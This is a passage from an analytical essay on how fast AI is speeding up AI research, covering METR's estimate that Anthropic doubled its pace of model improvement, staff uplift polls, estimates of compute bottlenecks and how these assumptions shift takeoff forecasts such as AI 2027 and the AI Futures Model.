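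*dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* disputes the comparison with people, because a teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent years learning how objects and other people behave, and evolution supplied some of the preparation. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, replies in the comments that no known algorithm could get the same preparation from videos and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The amount of outside feedback that matters here is how much a model needs after its general training. Patel argues that this is still far too much, since an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. But his argument is about today's models and doesn't show whether the amount is falling.

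Reinforcement learning also gets less information from longer tasks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that a model may have to produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded. If companies move on to training models on tasks that take months, each result will require more compute and arrive later. Models would have to learn more from each attempt to keep improving at the same pace.

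Models can create some of their own practice. In *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (2026), a model wrote exercises from a manual, and training on them produced a real but small improvement in its results in a separate examination. Only 1,026 of the 6,705 exercises it proposed in one set were usable. *Learning by Doing* (2026) tested a system that turned records of a teacher model's successful work into reusable instructions. On one benchmark, these instructions raised the success rate by 17 percentage points on tasks the teacher had always completed, but by only 0.6 points, within the margin of error, on tasks it had never completed. On another, the success rate on tasks the teacher had failed rose by 2 to 5.6 points. In both studies, software could check the answers. These results suggest that models that practise alone may become more reliable at what they can nearly do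 already, but still need outside feedback for work that is new to them.

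## Acceleration measured inside AI companies

AI companies hold the best data on how fast AI research is going and what limits it, and they publish little of it. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic, where it interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens that METR used mostly to analyse data. METR controlled its conclusions, but Anthropic could decline requests and remove non-public information from the published version.

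METR measured how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Drawing conclusions about bottlenecks from this also requires knowing how much AI has increased the company's research labour and how much its research compute grew over the same period. The evidence on both is much weaker than the evidence on the pace of improvement.

### Twice the earlier pace

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast instead.

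The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Such an index has no natural unit, so analysts have to assume how task difficulty is distributed. Other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

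When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations, and there isn't enough public data to tell which is right. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the apparent acceleration an error. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would distort the comparison.

Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, and an otherwise unchanged rate. The internal models make a lasting change more plausible, and they raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

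On the other hand, Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which makes the later increase look larger. One year is also short enough that a single new method could account for most of the increase. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration, mainly in programming and mathematics, began around the release of reasoning models in 2024. A new method such as reasoning can raise the pace for a while without any change in how much AI helps researchers.

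### How much of it came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80 percent. The estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

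AI still mainly helps people do research. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw early signs that it soon might. The measurements therefore come from a period when people still directed the work, while most takeoff forecasts are about what happens after that.

METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This is evidence against a bottleneck so tight that progress is about to stop speeding up. Bottlenecks could still be tightening gradually, because progress can keep accelerating while each increase in labour helps less than the last, as long as labour grows fast enough.

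Readers can't check even this much, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would bear most directly on the elasticity of progress to labour. METR was unsure how to interpret much of what it saw, since many of the data had several plausible explanations.

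### The August risk report and Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's own risk report, published in August, said AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and described a speed-up of more than two as plausible. According to Brinsa, METR used the private figures to convert one of the company's indicators into a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that describing this as "roughly two" would have told readers more than describing it as less than two.

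METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it. In Cotra's summary, the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and that the increase plausibly come from AI rather than from more compute or other inputs. In early November, Anthropic warned in its filing to sell shares to the public that it might imminently meet this threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic already had.

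Anthropic said in an amended filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The statement is therefore partly a forecast and adds little to METR's measurement as evidence about bottlenecks.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra's estimate that a doubled pace now takes a labour uplift of about ten has three steps.

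The first allows for the part of AI progress that comes from larger training runs, which METR found had not grown any faster than before. If software supplied a share s of progress at the old pace, and overall progress is now P times as fast, software progress must have sped up by a factor of

m = 1 + (P − 1)/s

With P = 2, m is 2.5 if software supplied two thirds of earlier progress and 3 if it supplied half. This calculation assumes that each point on the index corresponds to the same proportional gain in training compute or software efficiency. Cotra widens the range to 2–3, partly because not all of the acceleration comes from AI.

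Cotra then uses software progress to calculate the labour uplift. With an elasticity of one half, the uplift has to be the square of m, or between 4 and 9. The table repeats the calculation for other values, assuming that two thirds of the old progress came from software.

| Overall speed-up from AI | Speed-up in software progress | Uplift needed at elasticity 0.7 | Uplift needed at elasticity 0.5 | Uplift needed at elasticity 0.3 |
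|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 1.7 | 2.05 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 11 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 21 |
| 3 | 4 | 7.2 | 16 | 100 |

The first row is METR's estimate for all developers, on the assumption that AI caused the whole acceleration. The second is close to what the 1.9 would fall to if AI caused 80 percent of the increase. All four speed-ups are within the range METR considers possible, and all three elasticities are within the range Redwood Research finds plausible, so the uplift could be anywhere from 2 to 100.

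The last step allows for the time that has passed, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Growth in staff and compute used to be enough to make up for this, but the number of human staff is still growing at about the old rate. Unless compute grows faster, AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about ten, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

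The size of this adjustment depends on the returns to software research, r, and on how long AI has been driving the acceleration. Suppose that software efficiency used to grow threefold a year, that AI then suddenly makes it grow 2.5 times as fast, and that the elasticity of progress to labour is one half. To hold the new pace, the uplift has to rise as follows:

| Time at the new pace | Uplift needed if r = 1.9 | Uplift needed if r = 1 |
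|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 3 months | 10 | 14 |
| 6 months | 15 | 32 |
| 12 months | 36 | 170 |

Cotra's figure of ten corresponds to about three months at the higher value of r. If AI alone had doubled the pace for the whole year, the uplift would now have to be at least 36, about three times the average reported by Anthropic's staff. Other inputs therefore probably helped for much of the year, or the assumed returns are too low. METR's view that AI became the main cause only after late 2025 fits the first explanation.

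Cotra's calculation assumes a constant elasticity, but if we measured the uplift directly, we could instead infer the elasticity from the uplift and the pace of progress.

### Staff polls

In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, Anthropic's staff said that the company's most capable internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the estimate of ten. The agreement is not strong evidence, because the calculation behind that estimate could have produced a much smaller or larger number, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

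A survey that Anthropic published with Mythos in April had given a figure of about four. Redwood Research asked what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it. Employees would have overstated the uplift if they thought of the time AI saved them on particular tasks. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a similar survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, question framing and coarse answer options.

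People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's early 2025 experiment, AI tools made experienced open-source programmers about 20 percent slower, but the programmers believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. Those tools were much weaker than today's, and many of the programmers had little practice with them, so people at Anthropic may now misjudge the effect by a different amount or in the other direction.

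METR has found it difficult to repeat the experiment. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Refusal is probably most common among developers who expect the most help from AI, so the new data probably understate its effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

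### A count of code

Kwa inferred the uplift from output instead. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and research output depends equally on code and on everything else they do, then

uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This assumes that AI doesn't help at all with the other half of the job, so the true uplift could be higher.

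The uplift is about 2.8 regardless of how easily coding can replace other research work. If the two are poor replacements for each other, researchers would move time from coding to other tasks, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for them to still produce eight times as much code. If they are good replacements, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, and some of the additional code would come from those extra hours rather than from faster work.

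The count is also evidence against the claim that the tasks AI can't do limit research as strictly as Amdahl's law implies. Even if coding took no time, researchers could do only twice as much other work. If each piece of code were useful only with a fixed amount of that work, they would have a use for only twice as much code. Because they wrote eight times as much, Kwa concludes that code and other research work can partly replace each other, at least if researchers are using their time sensibly.

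The increase in lines of code may overstate the increase in useful work, because code written with AI may be longer and worth less. In METR's early-2025 data, programmers wrote roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.8 gives a real increase of 4.4-fold and an uplift of about 2.1. AI also makes it easy to write software that nobody would have bothered with before. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, suggested that the amount of valuable code might have risen only about 2.5-fold, which would make the uplift about 1.6. Kwa's own central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with it. If Rush is right, the evidence against strict limits is also weak, since a 2.5-fold increase is not far above the twofold maximum that such limits would allow.

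Some of the difference between 2.5 and 12 arises because Kwa's data end in June and the later poll was about a newer model. But a rise in uplift from 2.5 to 12 in about four months would have multiplied research labour almost fivefold, so it is more likely that the poll figure is too high, that Kwa's estimate leaves out a lot of AI's help, or both.

### A controlled test of two models

A randomised trial avoids some of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

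Everyone worked on the same task, so participants could not inflate the result by choosing work that suits AI. Nobody had to work without AI, because both groups had a model, but this means the trial measures the uplift from changing models, not the total uplift from AI. The task was a single piece of engineering that anyone could check by timing the script, and AI probably helps most with tasks like this. The speed-up may be smaller for work such as choosing a research direction, but a gain this large between two models makes it hard to believe that the uplift at Anthropic has stayed the same.

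### Growth in research compute

All of these comparisons treat labour as the only input that changed. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that research compute probably grew faster too, and that it accounts for a large part of the acceleration METR attributes to AI. The argument uses Redwood Research's formula, with exponents of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on research compute.

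Suppose that AI multiplies effective labour by K. Each chip then becomes more valuable, because researchers have more ideas to test on it. Under this formula, the value of another chip depends only on the ratio of labour to compute. If chips keep costing the same, a company that spends its money well will add them until research compute has grown K-fold as well. Software progress then speeds up by

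K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

and on a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55 percent of the increase and compute 45 percent. Applied to the 80 percent of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, this gives 44 percent for AI and 36 percent for compute, with the remaining 20 percent due to other causes.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but faster growth in research compute could still be one. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives supporting remarks from METR's interviews, including one from a researcher who described being limited only by ideas and compute, and no longer by code. METR expected no significant shortage of experiment compute over the next year, and Tadepalli attributes this expectation to Anthropic's ability to assign more chips to research.

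The weakest assumption is that another chip always costs the same. Anthropic has to buy each additional chip in a tight market or take it from training or customers. If the cost rises steeply, the company would add fewer chips, and AI's share of the credit would be larger. Tadepalli calculates that this share reaches 80 percent only if the cost of an additional chip rises about 2.5-fold each time research compute doubles. Chips are scarce enough that such a steep rise isn't absurd. Figures for how fast Anthropic's research compute grew over the year would help to estimate AI's share. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes only one snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, but a series of snapshots that separated experiments from training could show this growth.

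Whether Tadepalli or METR is right about the share depends partly on what the question means. If Anthropic bought more research compute *because* AI had made its researchers more productive, AI originally caused the whole increase. But a company that can't get more chips would get only the part due to labour, which is the part that matters for a software intelligence explosion.

Extra research compute also reduces the uplift needed to explain the acceleration. Under the formula, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes an uplift of about 5.3 if compute kept to its old trend, but only 2.5 if compute grew in proportion to the uplift. The lower figure matches Kwa's central estimate. The match may be a coincidence, but a doubled pace would still require far less than the 12-fold uplift that staff report.

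### Below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues used reports of AI's help to engineers to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or compute. In their model, better algorithms affect later progress in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps with finding it. Acceleration sustains itself if

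(direct effect) + (effect of capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

Each term is an elasticity. The direct effect alone is below one in the industries economists have studied, so reaching one also requires AI's help.

They find that AI progress sustains its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI capability, makes research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised research productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents became available. At that rate, productivity doubles every eight points, but it would have to double every five. They conclude that AI progress is probably not sustaining its own acceleration yet.

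They published this in September, before METR's assessment, but the two findings are compatible. Anthropic's pace could double while its staff and compute were still growing, even if the feedback from AI was too weak to sustain the acceleration without that growth.

The gap between 9 and 15 percent is small compared with the uncertainty about uplift. Over a gain of 16 points, for example, a 9 percent return compounds to a fourfold uplift and a 15 percent return to a ninefold uplift. Anthropic's two staff polls put uplift at fourfold and twelvefold. Such a calculation could therefore place the company on either side of the threshold, depending on the poll used and how much the index had risen.

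Cunningham and colleagues also find ample evidence that the return has been increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The increase counts against the idea that bottlenecks have already cancelled the benefits of more capable models. But the return depends on both how much labour a better model adds and how much that labour speeds up research. It could rise because newer models are much more useful to engineers, even if a shortage of compute meant that each unit of labour sped up research less than before.

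### The elasticity that these figures imply

We can now combine the uplift with the pace. If labour grew by a factor of U and made software progress m times as fast, the average elasticity over that change was

ε = ln(m) / ln(U)

The table uses m = 2.5, which follows from a doubled pace. The last column is based on Tadepalli's assumption that research compute grew by the same factor as labour, with an exponent of 0.45 on compute.

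| Source of the uplift figure | Uplift | Elasticity if research compute kept to its trend | Elasticity if research compute grew as much as labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| Staff survey, April | 4 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Staff poll, October | 12 | 0.37 | Below zero |

An elasticity of 1.0 would mean that compute hardly limited research, and a value below zero would mean that more labour slowed research down. Before AI contributed much, the elasticity was probably between 0.3 and 0.7. The results in the table include values above, inside and below that range, so they are consistent with bottlenecks that eased, held steady or tightened. The negative value also shows that some of the claims contradict each other. If labour and research compute had both grown 12-fold beyond their old trends, Redwood Research's formula would make software progress 12 times as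 fast, not 2.5 times.

Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, which makes the comparison harder. If the 12-fold uplift is taken at face value and research compute stayed on trend, a constant elasticity of one half implies that software progress should be about 3.5 times as fast as before. With r at 1.9, the loss of easy improvements lowers this to between 2.2 and 2.8 after three to six months at the higher pace. If labour and compute are instead complements, with the value of ρ from American manufacturing (−0.4), the formula gives 2.6 even without this effect. METR's assessment implies about 2.5, which fits a steady bottleneck and a tightening one about equally well.

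Changes within the year would be more informative. If the uplift really tripled between April and October and the elasticity stayed at one half, software progress should have sped up by a further factor of 1.7, less any slowdown from exhaustion. A smaller increase could indicate tightening bottlenecks. Nobody outside the company can make this comparison, because METR's public estimate is an average for the whole period since October 2025 and the two polls may not have asked the same question.

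Forecasts are not much better at separating the two quantities. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's result suggests that this was too low, but the reason could be that AI added more labour than Greenblatt expected, that the labour helped more, or that Anthropic bought more research compute.

A longer record may be hard to collect, because Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, and Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on many of its benchmarks. Data from a company with many more chips per researcher would help more than another year of data from Anthropic. If compute is becoming the limit, the same AI models should speed up research more at that company than at Anthropic.

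## What each assumption does to takeoff forecasts

Faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, so an assumption about bottlenecks affects a takeoff forecast at every round of this loop.

### Eight years of progress under three assumptions

The figures in this example are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose that AI gives a company's researchers a labour uplift of 4. The uplift then doubles with each step, where a step is a year's worth of progress at the pace the company kept before AI helped. If progress now runs v times as fast as that old pace, a step takes 1/v years. The speed depends on the uplift, U, in one of three ways:

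- If bottlenecks hold steady, the elasticity stays at 0.5 and v = U^0.5.
- If bottlenecks tighten, labour and compute follow the CES formula with ρ = −0.4 and equal weights.
- If bottlenecks ease, v = U^a, where a rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1 and then stays there.

In the third step, for example, the uplift is 16. With steady bottlenecks, progress is √16 = 4 times as fast as before, so the step takes a quarter of a year. The table gives the speed for each step, with the time in years in brackets.

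| Step | Labour uplift | Bottlenecks hold steady | Bottlenecks tighten | Bottlenecks ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.0 (0.50) | 1.8 (0.55) | 2.0 (0.50) |
| 2 | 8 | 2.8 (0.35) | 2.3 (0.44) | 3.5 (0.29) |
| 3 | 16 | 4.0 (0.25) | 2.8 (0.36) | 7.0 (0.14) |
| 4 | 32 | 5.7 (0.18) | 3.2 (0.31) | 16 (0.06) |
| **Steps 1–4** | | **1.3 years** | **1.7 years** | **1.0 years** |
| 5 | 64 | 8.0 (0.13) | 3.7 (0.27) | 28 (0.04) |
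| 6 | 128 | 11 (0.09) | 4.0 (0.25) | 49 (0.02) |
| 7 | 256 | 16 (0.06) | 4.4 (0.23) | 84 (0.01) |
| 8 | 512 | 23 (0.04) | 4.6 (0.22) | 147 (0.01) |
| **Steps 5–8** | | **0.3 years** | **1.0 years** | **0.1 years** |

Compared with steady bottlenecks, tightening bottlenecks add only about four and a half months to the first four steps but triple the time for the next four. With steady bottlenecks, each step takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so the total time never exceeds 1.7 years, however many steps the company completes. Completing unlimited steps in that time is impossible in practice, but the calculation shows how strongly the assumption's effect compounds. If bottlenecks tighten, progress never exceeds 5.7 times its old pace, so every later step takes at least nine weeks.

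In the last column, the higher exponent applies to the whole uplift, which assumes that better AI changes how research works as well as adding labour. If the higher exponent applied only to the latest doubling, the first four steps would take about 1.15 years instead of 1.0. The example also treats all progress as software progress and leaves out exhaustion, so real takeoffs would be slower in all three cases.

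The starting uplift is uncertain too. The next table changes it and gives the time in years.

| Starting uplift | Steps 1–4, steady | Steps 1–4, tightening | Steps 5–8, steady | Steps 5–8, tightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.45 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.23 | 0.90 |

For the first four steps, the starting uplift affects the time more than the choice between the two assumptions does. With steady bottlenecks, raising the uplift from 2 to 8 halves the time, while switching assumptions changes it by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. For the next four steps, switching assumptions changes the time by a factor of 2.3 to 4. If bottlenecks tighten, the starting uplift has almost no effect on these later steps, because the company is already close to its maximum speed.

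### A forecast from 2023

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes one of the first detailed takeoff models, which Tom Davidson built for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The model measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that training the second kind of AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

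The tasks that AI can't yet do are one of the main bottlenecks in Davidson's model. Davidson guessed that automating 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed it up about 1.3 times, and automating 40 percent about 1.8 times. Amdahl's law would allow at most 1.25 and 1.67, so the remaining tasks limit progress almost as strictly in these guesses as they would under that law. The limit then eases as AI takes over more tasks. In simulations, AI's help with its own development made takeoff about 2.5 times shorter.

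Assuming that full automation comes by 2100, Davidson gave a 25 percent chance that takeoff would last less than one year, 50 percent less than three years and 80 percent less than ten. These figures depend heavily on how much compute fully capable AI needs, for which Davidson's median was 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. Lowering the median to 10^31 raises the chance of a takeoff within one year to about 40 percent and within three years to about 70 percent. Davidson explains that a wide gap between partial and full automation is more plausible if full automation is very difficult to reach. The difficulty of the last tasks therefore affects both when takeoff begins and how long it lasts.

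A later retrospective, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that Davidson had predicted spending and chip prices well but had put algorithmic progress at 30 percent a year, when the actual rate was 200 percent. This error was about the ordinary pace of progress, so it doesn't show whether the model's bottlenecks were too strong or too weak.

### The multipliers in *AI 2027*

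*AI 2027* describes a fictional company that reaches a tenfold progress multiplier in 2027, shortly before it creates a superhuman AI researcher. The takeoff forecast behind the story has no single parameter for bottlenecks. The forecasters judged the multiplier separately for each stage, so the strength of bottlenecks can change from one milestone to the next, but readers have to infer that strength from the multipliers.

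The multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher is 25. AutomatedCorp, the imaginary company staffed by these researchers, has about 160 times as much labour as an ordinary AI company after penalties for parallel work, ignoring quality. A 25-fold speed-up would require an average elasticity of about 0.63, which is towards the upper end of Redwood Research's plausible range for today's value. The forecast can hold without bottlenecks easing by this point, but not if they tighten much.

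The later multipliers require a higher ρ. Under the CES formula with equal weights, progress can reach 2,000 times the old pace only if ρ is above about −0.09. The table shows how the forecast would change if the multiplier hit a lower ceiling, or if the first multiplier were halved. The human-only times of 3.4, 19 and 95 years come from *AI 2027*.

| Assumption | Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | To superintelligent researcher | To artificial superintelligence | Total |
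|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original multipliers (5, 25, 250) | 8 months | 9 months | 5 months | 1.8 years |
| First multiplier halved to 2.5 | 16 months | 9 months | 5 months | 2.5 years |
| Ceiling of 32 (ρ = −0.2) | 8 months | 9 months | 3 years | 4.4 years |
| Ceiling of 5.7 (ρ = −0.4) | 8 months | 3.3 years | 17 years | 21 years |

Halving the first multiplier adds eight months. A ceiling of 32 leaves the first two stages unchanged but adds more than two and a half years to the last. A ceiling of 5.7 lengthens the takeoff from less than two years to about two decades. These ceilings are generous, because a company whose labour and compute follow the formula would only approach them. The times for humans alone are also guesses, especially the 95 years, and an error in them would change the total in proportion.

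According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, *AI 2027* answers the objection about compute by pointing out that smarter researchers use it more efficiently. The blog adds that about half of AI progress since 2020 came from better algorithms, so if algorithms improved ten times faster, overall progress would be five times faster even with no growth in compute. The arithmetic is right, but it concerns the contribution of larger training runs. It assumes the tenfold speedup, which a shortage of compute for experiments might prevent. The point about efficiency is a better answer, but to get from a ceiling of 32 to a multiplier of 250, researchers would have to learn at least eight times as much from each unit of compute.

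Events since publication have not clearly confirmed or refuted this forecast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to the pace of progress at Anthropic is five months ahead of the scenario. Naam finds that the tasks AI completes with 80 percent reliability in the scenario are more than 100 times as long as those in internal data from OpenAI and Google. Both findings could be right if AI mostly speeds up research by doing many short tasks. In that case, people would still supply the judgement that connects the tasks, and the later multipliers would depend on AI learning to supply it.

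### Serial delays in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has since replaced the separate multipliers with a simulation, the AI Futures Model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that part of the model combines human programmers and AI agents into a total amount of coding labour. A parameter controls how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty. AI might learn most of them early and then struggle with a long tail of hard ones, or it might learn nearly all of them at about the same time. The task bottleneck eases gradually in the first case and abruptly in the second.

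The same update gives a simpler forecast of when AI could replace a company's human programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, estimated that coding uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that replacing the programmers would take an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If today's uplift were 4, it would take 13 months. The starting uplift therefore strongly affects when takeoff begins, but it has much less effect on the later stages.

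In earlier versions of the model, each software improvement took effect immediately. The 2026 version simulates the training run a company needs before it can use the improvement, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. A company could shorten the wait by training an existing model further or by making training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much time these methods can save.

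A serial delay like this can tighten even when the elasticity of progress to labour, measured between training runs, is constant. Suppose each step in the earlier example also requires one month of training, which faster researchers can't shorten. With steady bottlenecks, training takes 14 percent of the first step and 65 percent of the eighth, and steps 5 to 8 take about 0.65 years instead of 0.3. After that, further uplift hardly helps unless the company also finds a way to train faster.

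The forecasters disagree about what else to include. Brendan Halstead expects real research to have serial steps that the model lacks, and so gives a 25 percent chance that takeoff lasts at least six months even where the model predicts less. Takeoff here runs from AI that can replace the programmers to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Eli Lifland points out that the model assumes data improves in proportion to algorithms, and guesses that modelling data separately would delay the first milestone a little. But both think the model makes slow takeoffs too likely, because it leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips.

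### The November update

From METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace, Lifland and colleagues infer that AI is speeding up progress 1.7 times. Even under the most aggressive set of assumptions, the model had assigned less than a 4 percent chance to a speedup of at least that size by November 2026. They then used several methods to make new forecasts of when an AI researcher will be so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI.

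| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent rise in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in staff's self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Continue the rise in uplift per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

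The first three methods do not model any further acceleration from automation. They don't model bottlenecks explicitly either, but the trends they continue already reflect any recent tightening. If bottlenecks tightened faster than before, these dates would be later. Still, the first method gives 2027 even if AI's growing help never raises the pace above its recent level, so a forecaster can accept that date without expecting a runaway acceleration.

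The last method is more sensitive to the model's structure. It keeps the original equations and discards every simulation in which the speed-up in November 2026 is too small. The remaining simulations use unusual combinations of assumptions that make AI's help grow quickly and also predict fast progress afterwards. If AI's real contribution was smaller than 1.7, perhaps because research compute grew faster than usual, the method would keep the wrong simulations. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates became later, because AI's help grew more slowly in the remaining simulations.

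They tried to find out why the original model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions. The surprise is a reason to expect weaker bottlenecks later if labour helped more than expected, but not if AI simply supplied more labour. They still give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work arrives before 2028. That would require rapid progress in many fields with slower feedback after the superhuman researcher appears, so it depends on bottlenecks much more than the first date does.

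### Forecasts based on the returns to research

Other forecasters use r, the returns to software research, instead of modelling each bottleneck separately. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden start r between 0.4 and 3.6 and let it fall as software approaches its limits. This fall does not depend on the amount of labour per chip.

A tightening compute bottleneck could lower r much sooner because, with compute fixed, r is proportional to the elasticity of progress to labour. The table shows how much labour would have to grow under the CES formula before r fell to 1 and progress stopped accelerating, if the elasticity starts at one half and β does not change.

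| ρ | If r starts at 1.2 | If r starts at 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 29 times | 84 million times |
| −0.2 | 5.4 times | 9,200 times |
| −0.4 | 2.3 times | 96 times |

In Davidson and Houlden's model, an r that starts at 1.2 falls to 1 once software is between 10 and 460 times more efficient. If AI labour grows in proportion to software efficiency, bottlenecks with a ρ of −0.2 or −0.4 would end the acceleration before the limits of software did. With a ρ of −0.1, either could end it first. The bottleneck assumption is therefore decisive if r starts only slightly above 1, but matters much less if r starts near the top of their range.

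Chan and colleagues make a simpler forecast that keeps the returns constant. They average published estimates from three areas of AI research, which gives 1.40 for λ, the exponent on research effort, and 1.01 for β. When AI does all the research, each doubling of software efficiency speeds up progress by a factor of 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after nine doublings, which take about 17 months.

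The calculation leaves out compute and data bottlenecks, as they acknowledge, and its estimate of returns comes from years in which compute also grew. If labour accounts for only half of those returns, λ falls to 0.70, below β, and progress slows instead of accelerating. Each doubling then takes 24 percent longer than the last, and nine doublings take more than nine years. An error in the starting pace would change all the times in proportion. With the original λ, if the first doubling took nine months, twice as long as in their calculation, the total for nine doublings would rise from 17 months to 34.

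AI progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, but the simulations left out experiment compute, so they can't show how much a compute bottleneck would matter. *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of the whole economy, lets users choose how strongly AI and human inputs complement each other, but a forecaster of AI research would still have to supply a figure for how strongly labour and experiments complement each other.

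### Three years of progress in one

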